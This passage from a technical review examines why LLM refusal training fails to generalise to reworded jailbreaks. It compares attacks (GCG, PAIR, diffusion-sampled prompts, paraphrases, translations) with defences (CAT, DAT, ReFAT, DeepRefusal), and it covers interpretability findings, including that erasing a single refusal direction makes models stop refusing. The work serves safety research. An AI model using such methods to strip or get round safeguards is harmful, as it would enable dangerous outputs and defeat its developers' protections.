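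The perturbation makes the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely, and the weight update does the reverse. The last term keeps the model's answers to ordinary prompts close to what they were before.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, as percentages of the 100 JailbreakBench requests. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) perturbs a fixed set of requests, and MixAT combines such perturbations with text attacks. BON is the attack that uses scrambled copies. The last column instead shows the percentage of prompts the model answered in XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous.

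| Added training | GCG | PAIR | Scrambled copies | Request repeated | Diffusion samples | Any attack | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 46 |
| Diffusion prompts, no perturbations | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 54 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46 |

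CAT nearly eliminated GCG's success but hardly reduced that of the diffusion samples. Training on diffusion prompts without perturbations had nearly the opposite effect, as the samples rarely succeeded but scrambled copies often did. DAT protected against both, and the share of requests that at least one attack broke fell to 36%. On Qwen2.5 14B this share fell further, from 93% under CAT to 18% under DAT.

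However, PAIR got 20 tries per request and the diffusion model got 1,024. If every diffusion prompt had the same independent chance of breaking CAT's model, an 88% success rate after 1,024 tries would mean only about 4% after 20. The true rate after 20 tries would be higher because requests differ in difficulty, but it might not exceed PAIR's 13%. The gap between 13% and 88% therefore doesn't measure the difference between the two kinds of prompt.

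A better comparison is with repeating the plain request 1,000 times or trying 1,000 scrambled copies of it, neither of which ever broke CAT's model. New prompts from the diffusion model succeeded on 88% of requests with nearly the same number of tries, so the number of tries alone does not explain their success. This is the study's strongest evidence that perturbing known requests during training leaves other requests uncovered.

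The evidence that DAT covers these jailbreaks is weaker, because it was tested on prompts from the same diffusion model that generated its training prompts. The test requests were different, but their style was presumably similar. The success rate of PAIR, which was not used in training, was 13% against CAT and 8% against DAT, a difference of only five requests. Hu and colleagues motivate their method by noting that adversarial training had missed past-tense rewordings and translations, but they don't test it on either.

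### What the ablations and the bound add

If missing data are the problem, more samples should help. When Hu and colleagues increased the number of diffusion prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, the success rate of new diffusion samples fell from 54% to 22%. Compliance with harmless prompts stayed at about 40%, so the improvement didn't come from refusing more of everything. These runs evidently used different settings from the main run, in which the success rate was 32%, also with 16 prompts per behaviour, and the model answered more harmless requests.

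The quality of the samples mattered even more. Training on the 16 least effective prompts per behaviour, which failed even on the undefended model, left the attack success rate at 61%, higher than after training on a single effective one. Hu and colleagues conclude that the prompts have to be data-specific. However, they ranked the prompts by their success on the same model they were training. A prompt could have ranked highly because of a quirk of Llama 3, and adversarial training gains little from examples the model already handles. Ranking the prompts by their success on several other models would have distinguished between the two explanations.

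They also prove a bound. Suppose that the robust loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, and that the diffusion model's prompts for a given response differ from the natural ones by a total variation distance of at most $\varepsilon$ on average. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of prompts. For any one response, the expected loss under the two distributions can differ by at most $2M$ times the distance, and averaging over responses gives

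$$\left|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta) - \mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}(\theta)\right| \le 2M\varepsilon,$$

where $\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}$ is the risk over the diffusion model's prompts. A more faithful diffusion model thus brings the trainable risk closer to the real one.

This guarantee is weak. Two numbers between $-M$ and $M$ can never differ by more than $2M$, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is well below 1, and nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ without knowing the true distribution of prompts. The theorem also concerns the diffusion model's whole output, whereas the training used only the most effective 1.6% of it. An observation by Lüdke and colleagues gives some practical support to the idea that a closer match to natural text finds more of the uncovered prompts. Against MixAT's version of Llama 3, samples from a diffusion model trained on 580 billion tokens succeeded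 on 5% of requests, and samples from one trained on 2.3 trillion succeeded on 80%, though the two models differ in other ways too.

DAT also makes models refuse more harmless prompts. The share of harmless XSTest prompts that Llama 3 answered fell from 66% to 46%, and on Qwen2.5 14B it fell from 75% to 46%. Llama 3's score on a test of general knowledge didn't change, so the model became more reluctant to answer without becoming less able. CAT reduced Llama 3's compliance by the same amount but improved its robustness much less. When Hu and colleagues varied the strength of the training, DAT resisted diffusion samples better than CAT and MixAT at every level of compliance they compared. But both DAT models refused more than half of the harmless prompts, so they learned too broad a rule, and some of their robustness must come from that.

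### How natural the sampled prompts are

The argument depends on the diffusion samples being natural language, and Lüdke and colleagues support this with perplexity measurements. Their samples had about the same perplexity as ordinary user prompts and the JailbreakBench requests, so a perplexity filter would do little to separate them from ordinary prompts.

The three examples they print look less natural than one would expect from their scores. They contain stray line breaks, and one begins in the middle of a sentence. Another states its scenario twice in nearly the same words, which would lower its perplexity because repeated text is easy to predict. They read like scraps of web pages, perhaps because the model that wrote them learned from the web. Such text may well belong to what Addepalli and colleagues call the pre-training distribution, but few people would type it into a chat window,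 so it is a poor stand-in for what users write.

Some of the samples also drift away from the seed. A request for a blackmail message turned into a request for an alert about receiving one, and a request for a hateful speech turned into a request for a definition of hate speech and an example. Answers to these can still be harmful, but they may not answer the original request. The success rate also depends on the judge. On MixAT's version of Llama 3, the samples succeeded 88% of the time according to one judge and 45% according to another. On two other hardened versions, the rate fell only from 98% to 82% and from 100% to 91%, so most of the successes there don't depend on which judge is used.

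### Whether meaning is the dividing line

PAIR's results in Hu and colleagues' table show that adversarial training can also reduce the success of meaningful attacks, contrary to a simple reading of the earlier evidence. Although PAIR was a weak attack in this test, with 20 tries and a success rate of only 30% on the undefended model, CAT reduced that rate to 13% without training on any PAIR prompts, and MixAT reduced it to 3%.

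Lüdke and colleagues ran a control that better isolates the effect of rewording. They had an uncensored version of Llama 3 write 2,000 paraphrases of each request, told it to preserve the request's goal, and tested the paraphrases on three hardened versions of Llama 3 8B. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the model's internal activations, and circuit breakers divert internal states associated with harmful output. The figures are percentages of requests.

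| Target | PAIR, 20 tries | Scrambled copies, 2,000 | Paraphrases, 2,000 | Diffusion samples, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAT | 14 | 6 | 59 | 98 |
| Circuit breakers | 7 | 77 | 41 | 100 |
| MixAT | 1 | 2 | 20 | 88 |

With the same number of tries and no feedback, plain paraphrases succeeded against LAT and MixAT about ten times as often as scrambled copies. This is fairly good evidence that these two methods generalise better to damaged text than to reworded text. Against circuit breakers, scrambled copies succeeded more often than paraphrases, so the pattern doesn't hold for every method. Which attack works better depends on what each method trained against.

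The diffusion samples did far better than the paraphrases on all three. Lüdke and colleagues take this to mean that working backwards from an answer finds prompts that rewriting the request does not. Addepalli and colleagues also found that questions built from answers did better than paraphrases, in their case on models with ordinary refusal training. Part of the advantage probably comes from drift, since a prompt that asks for something slightly different has more ways to succeed. But both results suggest that a prompt's distance from the refused requests matters more than its fluency.

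### Refusal and distance from the examples

If refusal depends on coverage by the training examples, a model should become less likely to refuse as prompts get further from those examples. *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment to measure how fast this happens. It fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B to refuse selected jailbreak prompts from a collection of more than 80,000. The selection centres on 47 prompts with many close neighbours. The experiment then tests the models on 2,999 other prompts at varied distances from the training examples, measured in each model's own embeddings.

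A steep fall would mean that refusal training works mostly by resemblance, while a flat curve would mean that the model had inferred something general from a few examples. However, if distance is measured with the model's own embeddings, some decline is almost built in, because a model is likely to treat two prompts alike if it represents them alike. Comparing prompts at the same distance that differ in kind, such as a paraphrase and a scrambled copy, would be more informative. The incomplete-prompt results also suggest that the curve could fall below the model's original refusal rate, because tuning on some kinds of prompt made others more likely to succeed than before.

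## Explanation from inside the model: how harm and refusal are represented

A reworded request is close to the refused examples only if the model represents them similarly. The model turns each token of a prompt into a long vector of numbers, called its activation, and every layer updates this vector using the tokens before it. Anyone with the model's weights can read these activations and check where a jailbreak takes effect. A jailbreak might work because the model doesn't represent the reworded request as harmful, which would mean that its recognition of harm generalises poorly. Or the model might represent the request as harmful and answer anyway, which would mean that recognising harm doesn't reliably lead to refusal.

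### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in the activations of 13 open chat models, all from 2024 or earlier. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the activations at the tokens just after the instruction. These tokens belong to the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. If $\mathbf{x}(t)$ is the activation for prompt $t$ at a given layer and token position, the direction is the difference between two averages:

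$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}}\mathbf{x}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}}\mathbf{x}(t).$$

Each combination of layer and token position gives a candidate direction. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that best removed refusal when erased and best caused refusal when added, with little effect on other behaviour.

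To erase the direction, they scaled $\mathbf{r}$ to length 1, written $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, and replaced every activation at every layer and token with

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}.$$

This removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction and leaves the rest unchanged. The models had refused nearly all of the 100 JailbreakBench requests, and without the direction they largely stopped refusing. Adding $\mathbf{r}$ at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

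Editing the weights to erase this direction hardly changed the models' scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics, so refusal seems to be fairly separate from general ability. But after the edit, Llama 2 7B answered 79.9% of 159 HarmBench requests without a system prompt and only 22.6% with its default one, so something other than this direction apparently still caused refusals.

Later work also suggests that a single direction can control refusal well but does not fully describe it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites findings by Wollschläger and colleagues that whole cones of directions can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The directions differed, and refusals on safety grounds were more like one another than like refusals due to a lack of ability. Yet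 steering along any of the directions led to the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues sorted their prompts by harm, and the models refused nearly all the harmful ones, so the difference between the two averages could reflect either recognition of harm or the coming refusal. They acknowledge that the direction might represent harm or danger.

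### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the instruction, the activations of harmful requests resembled one another, whether or not the model went on to refuse. At the last token of the template, the activations grouped by whether the model refused, so answered harmful requests resembled answered harmless ones.

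Zhao and colleagues then computed a harm direction at the last instruction token. Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers couldn't distinguish the two by refusals alone. They therefore added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". The models normally answered "No" for harmless requests. Steering along the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally didn't change it.

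The result for the harm direction is convincing, because a general push towards declining would not produce an affirmative answer. The result for the refusal direction is weaker, because "No" is also a natural way to decline. The answer could have stayed the same either because the model's judgement hadn't changed or because the steering favoured negative replies. In a forum discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader asked what would happen without the two prescribed answers. The reply was that outputs could be mixed, with the model sometimes declining instead of answering the question.

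Some recognition of harm appears to exist before refusal training. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an exploratory report on an open model, found that harm directions from late in pre-training could steer the finished model, though only modestly. Directions from any stage after pre-training worked much better. Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions can vary across risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. A model could therefore have a general ability to refuse and still fail to recognise a particular kind of harm.

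### How suffixes capture attention

In a GCG attack, the suffix comes after the harmful request. A model computes each token's activations only from that token and earlier ones, so the suffix can't change the activations of the request. Any sign of harm in those activations remains, and for the attack to work, the suffix has to stop it from affecting the reply.

Arditi and colleagues tested one optimised suffix on Qwen 1.8B. Across 128 harmful requests, adding it reduced activation along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while adding a random suffix left activation high. They also examined attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew information from the request, but drew it from the suffix instead when the optimised suffix was present.

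Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested the idea on a much larger scale. They built 1,200 suffixes on Gemma-2 2B, each for a single request, and combined them with 741 harmful requests. They then took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to one later part of the text at a time. The attacks almost always failed when they blocked attention to the template tokens just before the reply, but only occasionally when they blocked it to other parts.

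GCG optimises the suffix to make the model start its reply with "Sure", but the suffix does more than produce that opening. When Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote an agreeable opening into the reply themselves and repeated the knockout, more than 60% of the attacks still failed for most suffixes. For the reverse test, they took 300 pairs of a failed and a successful attack on the same request and copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

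They also measured how much of the attention output came from the suffix. Let $Y_i$ be what token $i$ contributes to the last template token in one layer, and let $Y$ be the sum of all such contributions. The dominance of a stretch of text $\mathcal{T}$ is

$$\hat{D}_{\mathcal{T}} = \frac{\left\langle \sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}} Y_i,\; Y\right\rangle}{\lVert Y\rVert^2},$$

and the scores of all the tokens add up to 1. GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other kinds of suffix, including a handwritten jailbreak that ordered the model to cooperate. The contribution of the harmful request itself almost vanished.

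Suffixes with higher dominance worked on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest. The pattern also held among attacks that the model refused, so high dominance isn't just a side effect of compliance. When Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's prompt to the template tokens, GCG's success fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma-2 2B and from 60% to 24% on Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on two general benchmarks fell by at most about two points.

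This is good causal evidence that GCG works by suppressing the influence of a request the model could otherwise interpret. It fits the earlier finding that a suffix's success on a new request depends little on that request's meaning. However, the main analysis covers only one small model. The handwritten jailbreak also captured a good deal of attention, so GCG differs from fluent text partly in degree.

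### What fluent jailbreaks do to the two signals

A reworded request differs because the attacker replaces the tokens that would have signalled harm. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both signals in Llama 3.1 8B during three kinds of successful jailbreak. DAN is a handwritten role-play prompt, PAIR has another model rewrite the request, and CodeAttack hides the request in programming code. They read the signals from the prompt and from the first 32 tokens of the reply.

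| Input | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Active | Active | Strong |
| DAN | Active | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Active | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |
| Harmless request | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |

DAN's role play left the harm signal intact, while PAIR's rewriting weakened it, as one would expect if the signal depends on the words of the request. The model therefore seems to recognise the harm in a DAN prompt without refusing, but to miss it in a PAIR prompt. It still appears to have the relevant concept of harm, because once it has started complying with a PAIR prompt and writing the harmful content, its activations look much like those for an ordinary harmful answer.

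The PAIR result is hard to explain with a single refusal direction, because the refusal signal was active in these prompts and the model still answered. Chua and colleagues state elsewhere that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, but their PAIR measurements contradict this. One possible reason is that they took the readings in a late layer, where a signal may be present without much influence on the reply. The readings are also only correlations, so they don't prove that the weak harm signal caused the model to comply.

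Persuasion seems to leave much of a model's internal representation of harm intact. Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard, a detector that classifies a prompt by comparing the model's activations at the last instruction token with those for harmful and harmless requests. It correctly classified as harmful 75% of the persuasive prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. In most of these cases, therefore, Qwen2 represented the request as harmful but still answered it. This fits the view that persuasion works through competing objectives. In the remaining quarter, the persuasion or the rewording may also have hidden the harm.

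In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) examined 25 kinds of jailbreak on four models, including Vicuna and Qwen1.5. Effective jailbreaks lowered the harm signal on most of the models, but the size of the drop didn't clearly predict how well a jailbreak worked. They took their main measurement at the template marker that ends the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations reflect refusal more than harm, so some of the drop may have been in refusal. To reduce this problem, they repeated the analysis with an average over all the tokens of the prompt.

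None of these studies tested a change of tense. The best evidence here comes from OpenAI's o1 models, which often described a past-tense request as potentially harmful in their reasoning and then answered it. This resembles the pattern for persuasion more than the one for PAIR. But written reasoning doesn't directly show a model's activations, and models that don't reason before answering could behave differently.

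### A shared end state

GCG and fluent jailbreaks may affect the model differently at first but leave it in a similar state. For each kind of jailbreak, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery averaged the change in activations caused by adding the jailbreak to a request. They then subtracted the resulting vector while the model processed other jailbreaks that had succeeded.

On Vicuna 13B, subtracting the GCG vector stopped all 260 test prompts, which covered 13 kinds of jailbreak, most of them in readable language. Subtracting a vector derived from a handwritten prompt that asks for an agreeable opening also made Qwen1.5 14B refuse a GCG prompt. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left 66% of the attacks on Vicuna 13B working, so the effect wasn't just due to noise. A few jailbreak vectors were less effective, including one derived from a prompt that asks for an encyclopaedia article, which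 left 13% of the attacks working.

Every successful jailbreak turns a refusal into an answer, so each of these vectors should contain that change, and subtracting any of them should push the model back towards refusing. The result is therefore strong evidence that the attacks end in a similar state, but not that they reach it in the same way. It also suggests that a defence acting on this late state could stop both meaningless and fluent attacks, even if the model failed to recognise the prompt as harmful.

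### Transfer between similar models

If jailbreaks exploit the way a model represents text, they should transfer best between models that represent text similarly. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this on 20 open Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and sampled ten replies to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts.

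They measured similarity with harmless prompts only, so that refusal itself would not affect the result. For each model, they linked each of 10,000 prompts to the 100 prompts with the nearest activations. If $G_f$ and $G_{f'}$ are the sets of links for two models, their similarity is the share of links they have in common:

$$m(f,f') = \frac{|G_f \cap G_{f'}|}{|G_f \cup G_{f'}|}.$$

The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's average score on one predicted whether it would succeed on the other. No pair of highly similar models had low transfer, but similarity isn't necessary for high transfer, since some dissimilar pairs had it too. The relationship between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

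Angell and colleagues tested whether making two models more similar causes jailbreaks to transfer better between them. They trained a student model on a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixed with the student's own refusals of harmful ones. With Gemma-2 27B as teacher and Qwen2.5 14B as student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher. GCG suffixes built on the student also worked better on the teacher.

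*One Leak Away* (2025) reports a related result for models fine-tuned from the same base. Activations in the original Llama 2 7B predicted with about 75% accuracy whether a jailbreak would transfer to a fine-tuned version that was not used to train the predictor.

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks reflect a deeper flaw in how models represent text, not merely a failure of safety training to generalise to unfamiliar inputs. The later version of the paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), attributes transfer to similarity between models' representations rather than to isolated loopholes. The student experiment is good evidence that representations matter, because the student never saw how the teacher responded to a harmful request.

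But it doesn't count strongly against an explanation from the training data. A model's representations determine which prompts lie near the examples it was trained to refuse. If two models represent prompts similarly and were trained on similar safety data, their refusal training would fail to cover many of the same prompts. A sharper test would compare models that represent harmless text similarly but have different refusal training.

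R2D2 and Zephyr share a base model and much of their chat training, but R2D2 had extra refusal training. This greatly reduced GCG's success but hardly affected TAP's, so which jailbreaks work depends on refusal training as well as on shared representations. However, the extra training may also have changed how R2D2 represents text.

### Whether refusal follows the form of a request

One hypothesis from an online forum is that the refusal direction tracks the form of a request more than its danger. If so, a model refuses a command to write a dangerous guide partly because it is a command, and would not refuse a plain description of the same procedure. That would help explain why changing the form of a request can work so well as a jailbreak.

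The forum post that proposes this used 20 sets of four sentences. Each set had a command and a description, each in a harmful version and a harmless one, such as a tutorial on making candles. The post measured where the sentences fell, in nine models, along a direction computed from phrases of refusal and agreement. Whether a sentence was a command or a description accounted for about 64% of the variation not due to other factors, and whether its content was harmful or harmless accounted for about 8%.

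This evidence has several problems. The post's direction isn't the one Arditi and colleagues found, and the post reports no test of whether erasing or adding that direction changes what a model refuses. The pattern also appeared in models without safety training, which suggests that the direction reflects writing style rather than learned refusal. A description also contains no request, so there may be nothing to refuse. Arditi and colleagues, by contrast, compared harmful instructions with harmless ones, so a difference between commands and descriptions can't explain most of their result.

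To address the objection about its direction, the post computed a second one from the differences between harmful and harmless commands. This direction also tracked form far more than content. However, the post used principal component analysis, which usually subtracts the average before finding the main pattern. If the average was subtracted here, this would have removed the average difference between harmful and harmless commands, which Arditi's method keeps.

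Behavioural evidence supports only a weaker version of the hypothesis. The model that Klerings and colleagues examined most closely answered harmful requests more often when they were phrased as questions or conditionals than as commands, but it almost never answered those phrased as statements. The form of the answer may matter too. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge to argue that making a model answer with a letter suppresses refusal. It computes the refusal direction from prompts that a model refused and prompts that it answered. That contrast is closer to refusal itself, so applying the direction to the same requests phrased as commands, questions and conditionals would test the forum's idea better.

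### A test across languages

Translating a request keeps its meaning but changes nearly all its words, so it can help show which part of the process fails to generalise. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 other languages and computed refusal directions in several of them.

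The refusal directions for different languages were nearly parallel. Erasing the English direction made models comply with far more harmful requests in every language. Erasing the German, Chinese or Thai direction worked just as well, and compliance approached or exceeded 90% in all the languages that had been well protected. Refusal itself therefore seems to carry over across languages, although English probably dominated much of the training.

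The separation between harmful and harmless prompts carried over less well. Wang and colleagues measured it with the silhouette score. If $a$ is a prompt's average distance to the others in its group and $b$ its average distance to the other group, the score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

averaged over all prompts. A higher score means a clearer separation. The table gives the score first, followed by the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered.

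| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 / 1.9 | 0.39 / 9.6 | 0.31 / 0.4 |
| German | 0.22 / 3.5 | 0.24 / 13.5 | 0.29 / 1.4 |
| Chinese | 0.23 / 11.9 | 0.20 / 14.9 | 0.28 / 3.1 |
| Thai | 0.24 / 10.0 | 0.21 / 21.0 | 0.28 / 4.5 |
| Yoruba | 0.32 / 82.9 | 0.29 / 74.0 | 0.23 / 56.6 |

Of the five languages in the table, English had the clearest separation and the lowest compliance on all three models. Wang and colleagues conclude that poor separation is a key reason translated requests succeed. As this explanation predicts, harmful requests that the models answered had activations between those of refused requests and those of harmless ones.

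For the other languages in the table, the explanation fits only Gemma-2 well. On Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, Yoruba had the clearest separation after English but by far the highest compliance. The silhouette score measures how far apart the harmful and harmless prompts are, but not where they lie along the refusal direction. A model could separate the two groups in Yoruba and still represent both at points along that direction where it would normally answer.

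The refusal direction is still present in Yoruba, however. Gemma-2 answered 57% of harmful Yoruba requests before Wang and colleagues erased the English refusal direction and 87% afterwards, so that direction had been producing many of the model's refusals. The earlier step, in which a harmful request activates refusal, seems to be the one that generalises poorly. Translation changes a request more than paraphrase or a change of tense does, so refusal may fail at a different step in those cases. But the result does show that a model can have a general means of refusing without applying it to every wording of a request.

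## Training methods that extend refusal to rephrased requests

A model that already refuses plain requests may only need examples of the wordings it misses. Developers can add those examples to the training data, or they can use methods that try to make refusal carry over to rewordings the training never included. Both approaches risk making the model refuse harmless requests too.

### Adding refusals of reworded requests

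Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests reworded in the past tense. They paired 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 of the 100 JailbreakBench requests with a one-line refusal, and mixed in ordinary conversations so that the model would not refuse too often. They then tested the model on the other 50 requests, with 20 tries each, and used GPT-4 to judge the attacks. To measure over-refusal, they used JailbreakBench's 100 harmless requests on matching topics. The figures are percentages.

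| Refusals as a share of the training data | Past-tense attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74 | 3 |
| 2% | 24 | 6 |
| 5% | 0 | 22 |
| 10% | 2 | 32 |
| 30% | 0 | 61 |

Every run used the same number of refusals and varied only the number of ordinary conversations, from about 19,300 when refusals made up 2% of the data to about 900 when they made up 30%. The rise in over-refusal therefore shows the effect of including too few ordinary conversations alongside the refusals, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more data would improve the trade-off. The model trained on the 2% mix already compares well with Llama-3 8B, which had a similar attack success rate (27%) but refused 19% of the harmless requests.

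These results show that training a model to refuse past-tense requests carries over to new requests in the past tense. The results leave open whether it carries over to other rewordings, because GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the training and test questions from the same instruction, and the fine-tuned models were not tested on the future tense or any other form. Training on one form can even reduce refusal of another, as it did in the study of incomplete prompts.

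*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a training set with a much wider range of examples. It contains harmful and harmless prompts in both plain and adversarial forms. Without the harmless adversarial prompts, a model could learn to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. Training on the full set made a model safer on both plain and adversarial prompts, with no sign of exaggerated refusal. Training only on the plain prompts gave the best results on plain harmful requests but helped only slightly against adversarial ones. Training only on the adversarial prompts greatly improved resistance to adversarial attacks but not to plain harmful requests.

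Newer models show much the same weakness. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routine Compliance*, trained three open reasoning models from 2025 on 2,500 plainly harmful requests and 2,500 harmless but sensitive ones, none of them jailbreaks. They then tested the models on adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak. The share of unsafe or borderline replies fell from 82% to 74% on Qwen3-4B and from 77% to 65% on Qwen3-8B, but stayed at 83% on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. Over-refusal rose by two to three percentage points on all three.

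Another method, Distributional Adversarial Training, generates the missing examples automatically, but it improved only slightly on earlier adversarial training against PAIR, the one rewriting attack in its tests.

### Removing the refusal signal during training

Another option is to imitate a jailbreak's effect inside the model during training, so nobody has to write the jailbreak. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, first tested whether different attacks have a common effect by recording how GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and handwritten templates shifted the activations of three open models. On average, each attack moved the activations away from the refusal direction far more than expected by chance. When they reset activation along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests, most of the attacks stopped working.

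This seems to conflict with Chua and colleagues' finding that PAIR left the refusal signal active in Llama 3.1. But Yu and colleagues computed their direction from harmful and harmless prompts, so it may partly measure recognition of harm, which Chua and colleagues found was weakened.

Their method, Refusal Feature Adversarial Training (ReFAT), trains the model to refuse while this direction is missing. Every four training steps, it recomputes the direction at each layer from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. When the model then processes a harmful request, the procedure removes the direction with probability $p$ and trains the model to refuse anyway. If $H$ stands for the model's normal activations and $H - R$ for the activations without the refusal direction, the loss is

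$$\mathcal{L} = -p\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x;\, H-R)\right] - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x;\, H)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_u\mid x_u;\, H)\right],$$

where $x$ is a harmful request, $y$ a refusal, and $(x_u, y_u)$ a harmless request with a helpful answer. To reduce the loss, the model has to find other signs that a request is harmful. After training, it runs normally, with nothing removed. ReFAT is also cheap, since it needs about 1.5 forward passes per update where R2D2 needs 2,566.

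For the two attacks, the table shows percentages of 400 harmful requests, averaged over three judges. It also shows the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered. Plain refusal training used the same data as ReFAT.

| Model | Added training | GCG | PAIR | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 27.1 | 29.9 | 97.2 |
| | Plain refusals | 28.3 | 29.1 | 96.4 |
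| | R2D2 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 90.2 |
| | ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 97.6 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 63.5 | 69.7 | 92.4 |
| | Plain refusals | 57.5 | 43.4 | 88.4 |
| | R2D2 | 22.7 | 39.5 | 80.0 |
| | ReFAT | 16.6 | 21.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemma 7B | None | 61.4 | 38.4 | 89.2 |
| | Plain refusals | 54.7 | 29.5 | 88.4 |
| | ReFAT | 11.6 | 8.8 | 88.7 |

ReFAT cut the success of GCG, a token-level attack, by between half and four-fifths, and that of PAIR, a fluent attack, by between three-fifths and three-quarters, although it trained on neither. Training on plain refusals hardly affected GCG's success but reduced PAIR's by 26 points on Mistral. R2D2, which trains on GCG strings, helped far more against GCG than against PAIR on Mistral, as expected. On Llama 3 it helped slightly more against PAIR, so training on GCG strings can also help against attacks that rewrite the request.

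ReFAT's remaining failures suggest that the range of attacks it stops still depends on its data. Some of the GCG strings that jailbroke the ReFAT-trained Llama 3 made it answer in Italian or heavy slang, while the harmless requests used to compute the refusal direction were ordinary instructions. Yu and colleagues recommend computing the direction from more varied requests. They did not test paraphrases or changes of tense.

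Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, developed a related method called DeepRefusal. It computes a single refusal direction before training and then removes it at random places. If $h_{l,t}$ is the activation at layer $l$ and token $t$, and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ the direction scaled to length 1, the method replaces the activation with

$$h'_{l,t} = h_{l,t} - Q_l\, M_{l,t}\, \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top} h_{l,t},$$

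where $Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are each 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. At the chosen setting of $p = 0.5$, this removes the direction at about a quarter of all places at any one time. DeepRefusal also starts some of the training replies with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, so that the model learns to turn back after it has begun to comply.

DeepRefusal cut the success rate of GCG, a token-level attack, from 24% to 2% on Llama 3 8B, from 34% to 6% on Llama 2 7B, from 82% to 8% on Mistral 7B and from 46% to 0% on Gemma 7B. Plain refusal training on the same data raised GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B to 62%. Safety training on fluent prompts similarly made Qwen3 4B more vulnerable to GCG.

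There is less evidence on fluent attacks. Handwritten templates succeeded at most 1.5% of the time after the training, but a template can leave the harmful request in its original words. The success rate of CodeAttack, which hides the request in programming code, fell to almost zero on three models but was still 73.5% on Mistral. Xie and colleagues did not test PAIR, paraphrases or persuasion, so their results provide little evidence about reworded requests.

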